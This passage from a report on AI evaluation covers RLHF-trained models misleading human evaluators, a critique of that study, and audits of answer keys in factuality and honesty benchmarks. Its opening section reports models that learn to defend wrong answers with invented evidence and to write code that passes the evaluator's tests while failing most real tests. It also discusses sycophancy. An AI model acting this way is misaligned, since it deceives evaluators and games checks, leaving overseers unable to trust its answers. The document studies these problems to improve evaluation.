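| Rise in evaluators' approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

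Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the original study used ordinary training. They found that its code cut the reading passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. About 35% of the programming prompts were also cut short.

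The critics then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they again left out part of the text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators don't have full information either, although they had not mentioned this in their paper.

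The critique by Chandna and colleagues seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, but it re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In that study, people who could read the passage accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. The two studies are compatible if the cause was a reward that could not take the evidence into account. A rater who judges an answer without looking anything up is in the same position. *ContextRL* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It gave reward models wrong answers that had earlier passed as correct, and the models caught more of them as they received more reference information.

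### Public voting sites

Chatbot Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes, and developers also train reward models on those votes. Voters are mostly anonymous and untrained, and Wen and colleagues note that a voter may spend only about a minute on a comparison.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal found that bad votes can move a model by up to five places when they make up 10% of the total. The size of the effect depends on what the bad votes have in common. Suppose careful voters prefer model A to model B 52% of the time. If 10% of all votes are random, A still wins 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 51.8% of the votes. If the same 10% always go to B because its answers are longer, A wins only 46.8% and falls behind. Such votes would erase A's lead even if they made up just under 4% of the total. Close rankings on a voting site are therefore poor evidence about truthfulness, even when there are enough votes to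 make the margin of error tiny.

### Remedies tested on preference data

Asking about truth and style separately helps somewhat. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores tracked almost every type of error more closely when the same workers had first checked for specific errors, though this may partly reflect workers trying to be consistent. The workers also struggled to keep the criteria separate, marking responses to the wrong prompt as less factual even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They gave assertive text low error counts even when asked directly about factual errors, so a separate question does not replace checking. In the worked example, raising the share of raters who check from 10% to 50% would lift the true answer's share of the votes from 41% to 65%.

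The clearest evidence for giving raters tools comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The team built its preference data in stages:

1. People labelled a small set under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for fact-checking and could consult AI models, but the final decision had to be their own.
2. Several AI models labelled a larger set, using similar pairs from the human-labelled set as examples.
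3. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones.
4. It then looked for new pairs resembling those the reward model had got wrong and repeated the process, for eight rounds and about a million pairs.
5. Finally, automatic checks expanded the collection to 26 million pairs, chosen from 40 million.

For the first round, the team compared three ways for people to check the data. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across a group of benchmarks. The score rose by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had guidelines for each pair, and by 3.2 under the full protocol, which added tools such as search engines and AI assistants. Each method used a different subset of the data, which alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be chance. The 3.2-point gain is more convincing,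 though the test did not separate the effect of search engines from that of AI assistants. Filtering by AI models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

These averages cover much besides truthfulness, including mathematics, coding and safety. The new model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.6% on the factuality part of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, while the team's earlier model of the same size scored 69.9%. The team also reversed the labels of pairs it had discarded and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the overall average from 85.8 to 88.6. Many labels in public preference datasets therefore probably favoured the worse response.

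Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the ratings, by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common. In the example where only 10% of raters check, a penalty of 0.36 on the false answer would cancel its advantage and leave it at 30% of the model's answers. The penalty prevents sycophancy from getting worse but does not reduce it below its starting level. A team would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, and accurate truth labels to identify which user beliefs are false. The researchers proved that their penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested it in training.

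When a question has a known answer, developers can reward the model for matching it instead of using raters' judgments. In a comparison by Wen and colleagues, models trained this way became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. But the check has to be thorough. The programming reward in their main experiment was also automatic, but it covered only the two simplest tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and usually failed the evaluator's first test.

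## Auditing the answer keys of factuality and honesty benchmarks

Scoring a model against an answer key avoids raters' bias toward confident prose, but only if the key is correct. People wrote or labelled most of the keys in use, and the strongest models now make so few mistakes on some benchmarks that the key can contain more errors than the models' answers.

### What a faulty key does to the scores

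Suppose a short-answer benchmark has 1,000 questions and 50 of the answers in its key are wrong. A perfect model loses a point on each of those 50 and scores 95%. A score above 95% would be a warning sign, because a model can only get there by repeating some of the key's mistakes. Its training data may have included the key or the faulty website those mistakes came from.

Small differences between top models can then be misleading. Model A is right on 98% of the questions. Model B is less accurate but repeats half of the key's mistakes:

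| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 950 questions with a correct key | 931 | 912 |
| Points on the 50 questions with a wrong key | 0 | 25 |
| Measured score | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| True accuracy | 98.0% | 93.7% |

B comes out 0.6 points ahead, although A is over four points more accurate. That gap is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 1.5 points either way with 1,000 questions. Adding more questions of the same kind would shrink the margin but leave the order wrong.

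Hard benchmarks are especially prone to wrong answer keys, because developers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong. A question with a wrong key almost always passes this filter. Suppose 3% of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and the filtering models answer 60% of the sound questions correctly. The filter keeps nearly all of the 30 faulty questions and 388 of the 970 sound ones, so the error rate rises from 3% to 7%. If the models answer 90% correctly, only 97 sound questions remain and the error rate reaches 24%.

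Errors in the answer key also account for a large share of the best models' apparent mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, an image recognition test. Among the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of apparent errors were on images that an earlier re-labelling project or two AI judges had flagged as mislabelled.

### How to audit a key

A team that did not build the benchmark can still check it:

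1. Find out who wrote each answer, who checked it, which sources they used and when.
2. Read some graded answers to make sure that the software scores them properly.
3. Have experts check a random sample of the key to estimate its error rate.
4. Run several strong models from different developers. Have experts re-check every item on which the models agree with one another but not with the key, without telling them which answer came from where.
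5. Score the models with both the old key and the corrected one, and publish the changes.

In step 1, auditors should trace each question to its original source. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious items, then inspected them by hand. It found that errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had passed unchanged into later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same question. Other flagged items had no single best answer. Such items can still be useful for training, where noise averages out, but not for ranking models.

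Step 2 can explain a bad score before anyone looks at the answer key. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a run of the small model Qwen-2.5-7B on TruthfulQA in which the scoring software could read only 44% of the answers and counted the rest as wrong. At that rate, a model that was right 60% of the time would have scored about 26%. The paper recommends that scoring software be able to read at least 95% of answers.

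Step 4 finds many errors cheaply but does not give an error rate, so it must be combined with step 3. Suppose the models jointly contradict the key on 60 of 1,000 items, and experts find the key wrong on 40 of those. If the experts find two more errors in a random sample of 200 from the other 940, the best estimate is about nine errors among the 940, or 49 in total.

### Wrong labels in factual-consistency datasets

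In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) audited four datasets that record whether a text agrees with a source. They took 160 examples from each and had four language models label them, using four different prompts. Where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed.

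| Dataset | Models contradicted the label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

When the models disagreed with a label, the label was wrong in 28% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, so a team that adopted the models' verdicts would often have replaced a correct label with a wrong one. The contradicted labels were wrong more often, over two thirds of the time, when the models' confidence exceeded 95%.

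Nahum and colleagues also had three Mechanical Turk workers label each of 400 examples. Agreement among the workers was low, with a kappa of 0.07. The two experts reached 0.49 before discussion and 0.85 after it, although they judged only contested examples. The four models reached 0.52 with one another. GPT-4 reached 0.71, but only with itself under different prompts. The workers had met only minimal requirements, so the comparison applies to an untrained crowd, not to one that has passed a demanding qualification test.

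Correcting the labels changed the scores and the ranking. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and it moved from third to first of nine models. DeBERTa-v3 fell from 76% to 73% and from second place to eighth. The researchers had trained this smaller model on data from the same datasets, so it had probably learned some of the labelling errors.

These gains are probably somewhat too large. The experts re-checked only the examples where the models' answers differed from the original label, so every correction moved a label towards the models' answers, and GPT-4 was one of those models. Where the models made the same mistake as the original label, the mistake stayed in the corrected key and was still scored as correct.

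### TruthfulQA

Two outsiders tested Lin and colleagues' answer key for TruthfulQA and disagreed with it on 6% to 7% of the questions they checked. If half of those disagreements were errors in the key, a perfect model would score about 97%.

The best-known criticism concerns the choice of answers more than their labels. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Turner and Kurzeja showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions, by exploiting patterns in how the true and false options were written. Even if every label in such a test were correct, a high score would be weak evidence of truthfulness. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a new version that has one true and one false answer per question. An audit of any multiple-choice benchmark should therefore include a run in which the model sees only the options.

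### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

Trainers hired by OpenAI wrote SimpleQA's answer key, and Wei and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 3%. Some of the errors came from the sources. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later reworked the benchmark in *SimpleQA Verified* and tracked the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at each stage of the revision. The score combines the share of all questions the model answered correctly with the share it answered correctly among those it attempted.

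| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| After removing near-duplicates, balancing topics and respecting publishers' restrictions | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| After resolving conflicts between sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| After accepting a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| After keeping the hardest 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The two stages that repaired the key raised the score by 4.4 points, but choosing harder questions then reversed most of that gain. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore wrongly suggest that the faults hardly mattered.

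Nearly half of the repair's effect came from changing how the benchmark grades numbers. The original key recorded that 8,282 UN Volunteers served in a set of UN missions and agencies in 2019, and the grader rejected a model's answer of 8,333. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, about 1% either way. Small counts still must match exactly, while very large numbers may be off by about 5%.

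To resolve conflicts between sources, Haas and colleagues compared the original web pages with the answers of AI models that could search. They dropped 145 of the 1,218 questions (12%) and corrected others where they could. They had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which concentrates errors, so the 12% does not apply to SimpleQA as a whole. Even if none of the questions removed earlier was faulty, 145 questions are 3.4% of the original 4,326, so the true share of questionable items is probably above Wei and colleagues' 3%, though the two teams applied different standards.

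The final selection may also have affected the ranking. It used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find hard questions, and a benchmark built from one model's mistakes will tend to penalize that model and perhaps its relatives. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost at least 4 points, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both versions, so the new selection does not explain its first place. GPT-5's lead of 0.4 points over OpenAI's o3 is far too small to be meaningful with 1,000 questions.

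### Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the creation of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, most of them written by researchers and people with graduate degrees. Contributors had to submit questions that leading models could not answer, and a $500,000 prize pool rewarded the best ones. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions but did not have to verify the full solution. A question with a wrong answer in the key could therefore pass the model test, and the review was not designed to catch the error.

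In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions against published literature, using both human reviewers and AI. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported. HLE's creators ran their own checks and got lower figures:

| Check | Questions covered | Share disputed |
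|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 29% |
| HLE's creators, several reviewers | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% |
| The same review, counting any single dissent | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| HLE's creators, second audit | 200 from all subjects | 15.4% |

The creators argue that a single reviewer can easily miss the evidence for a correct answer, such as a decades-old paper. They also say that some answers rest on a contributor's own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The first point is a good reason to use several reviewers and let the question's author reply. The other two fit poorly with the creators' description of the answers as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If outside specialists cannot confirm an answer, a model's failure to give it is weak evidence of ignorance, even if the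 answer is right.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit done at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It drew on outside experts and repeated attempts by AI models, and the team's own experts made the final decisions. The audit confirmed 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One computer science question concerned a technique in which one model drafts text and another decides how much of the draft to accept. It asked what share is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The key's answer was less than 100%, because the two jobs use different computing routines that give slightly different numbers, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%.

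The 1,143 revisions are not a count of wrong answers, since many changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores. The published scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up

9.95 / 38.0 ≈ 26%

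of the set. The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other six models in the results table. Some of these changes fixed notation, so the share of wrong answers is lower.

| | Original HLE | HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
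| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Every model gained 8 to 12 points, but their order hardly changed. HLE's faults therefore distorted the gap between models and human experts more than the ranking of the models. They also distorted some gaps between models. Qwen's lead over DeepSeek, for example, shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8.

The models' confidence was also less misplaced than it had seemed. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. In many cases the model had confidently given a correct answer that the faulty key marked wrong. However, AI models helped find and repair the faults, so some revisions may have moved questions towards answers that models tend to give.

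In the second audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded physics benchmarks. On HLE's physics questions, with tools available, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% and Claude Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7%, which widened the gap between them from 0.3 to 3 points. The scores rose partly because the auditors excluded flawed questions, so the old and new figures cover different sets. Even so, it would have been badly wrong to conclude from the original 47% that these models fail half of expert-level physics questions. On three other physics benchmarks, the auditors examined 152 cases and blamed the benchmark or its grading software for 148 of them and the model for four.

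### What human labels can check in an honesty benchmark

An audit of an honesty benchmark has to treat its parts separately, because no rater can see what a model believes. In Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, the answer key affects only the accuracy score, because the honesty score compares a model's statement with its inferred belief. If the key wrongly marked the claim that coughing stops a heart attack as true, the accuracy score would be wrong, but a model that denied the claim in neutral conversation and affirmed it under pressure would still count as lying.

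Human labels help with the honesty score in another way. A person can read an answer and decide which position it expresses, which checks whether the software has read it correctly. Ren and colleagues' hand labels agreed with their software on 86.4% of 150 examples. Suppose the software wrongly labels the remaining 13.6% at random, and each answer either is a lie or is not. A model that lies 20% of the time would then appear to lie

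0.2 × 0.864 + 0.8 × 0.136 = 28%

of the time, and one that lies 30% of the time would appear to lie 35% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to about 7.

The person and the software label the same text, so their agreement does not show that the neutral answers reveal a belief. MASK asks the neutral question in several forms, which tests whether the model's answer is stable. A model that misrepresented its belief in the same way each time would still pass, and adding more raters could not detect this.

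### SAFE and its crowd labels

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known case for replacing crowds with an automatic judge. The judge, SAFE, splits a long answer into single facts, looks each one up with Google Search and checks whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with existing crowd labels on 72% of 16,011 facts, most of them about people's lives.

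The researchers then re-checked 100 of the disagreements. SAFE was right in 76, the human label in 19 and neither in five. If these rates hold across the 28% of facts in dispute, the human labels were wrong on about 23% of all facts (0.28 × 0.81) and SAFE on about 7% (0.28 × 0.24), plus any errors they shared. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the human raters.

This comparison favours SAFE because the human raters checked facts only against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who decided which side was right could search the whole web. A true fact missing from Wikipedia would count as a human error in the re-check, even though the rater had followed the instructions. The result shows that a judge with web search produces better labels than people restricted to one website, but not how SAFE would compare with people who had the same search engine and enough time.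 The re-check also did not cover the facts on which SAFE and the raters agreed.

### When crowd labels validate the judge

SAFE's 72% agreement with the crowd labels would have looked like a failure if the researchers had treated those labels as ground truth, as many teams do. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object that researchers justify automatic judges by their correlation with human ratings, although those ratings may not be valid themselves.

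The circularity can lead a team to choose the worse judge. Suppose a crowd is wrong on 20% of a set of true-or-false claims. A judge that is always right agrees with the crowd on 80% of them. A second judge repeats half of the crowd's mistakes and is right on everything else, so it is 90% accurate but also agrees with the crowd on 90% of the claims. A team that selects the judge with the highest agreement will choose the second one. If the team then uses that judge to check new crowd labels, it will mistake shared errors for evidence that the labels are correct.

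Sometimes human raters and the AI judge are given different tasks. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that tested AI judges on SummEval, a standard collection of rated summaries. Only one paper gave the judge the definition of fluency that the human raters had used, and the papers replaced the original five-point scale with scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100.

Automatic judges are still a reasonable replacement for an untrained crowd when reliable sources are easy to find. Nahum and colleagues estimate that model labels cost 100 to 1,000 times less than human ones, and their Mechanical Turk workers agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. The money saved can pay for experts to settle disputed claims and check a sample of the rest. Replacing the crowd is much harder to justify for myths that a judge may have learned from the same texts as the model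 it grades.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a formal way to decide whether a model can replace human raters. It needs at least three people, who label the same 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one person.
2. On each item, see whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both.
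3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well, and the same share for the person.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the reduced figure. If so, the model beats that person.
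6. Repeat this for everyone, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal label 100 claims, and Ana's labels and the model's are each compared with Ben's and Cal's. Ana agrees with them better on 12 claims, the model does on eight, and the two tie on 80. Counting ties for both, Ana's share is 92% and the model's is 88%. If the three annotators are experts, the allowance lowers Ana's share to 72%, and the model's is clearly higher. If they are crowd workers, her share falls only to 82%, and the six-point difference could be due to chance. The model can therefore pass even though it agrees with Ben and Cal less often than Ana does. Because the allowance can change the outcome, a team needs to set it before seeing the results.

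Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, nearly all of the models passed on four datasets and none passed on two. When the task was to rate how consistent summaries were with their sources, the small model Mistral 7B passed while stronger models failed. Human raters had given the top score 89% of the time, and Mistral also gave it to nearly everything. A judge that calls almost every answer accurate can therefore pass on data with few errors, even though it would be useless for finding them. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the rarer labels. A team could also test the judge on a set in which about half of the claims are false.

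The test measures how well a model agrees with people, not whether it is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as true and false, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score. If most raters believe a myth, a judge that correctly rejects it loses points. They therefore recommend using experts as raters wherever possible. They also describe a version for teams with only one expert, which tests whether the model agrees with the expert more closely than non-experts do. This version is better for factual claims if the expert has researched each answer, because it compares both the model and the crowd with the expert's answers instead of the crowd's own opinion.
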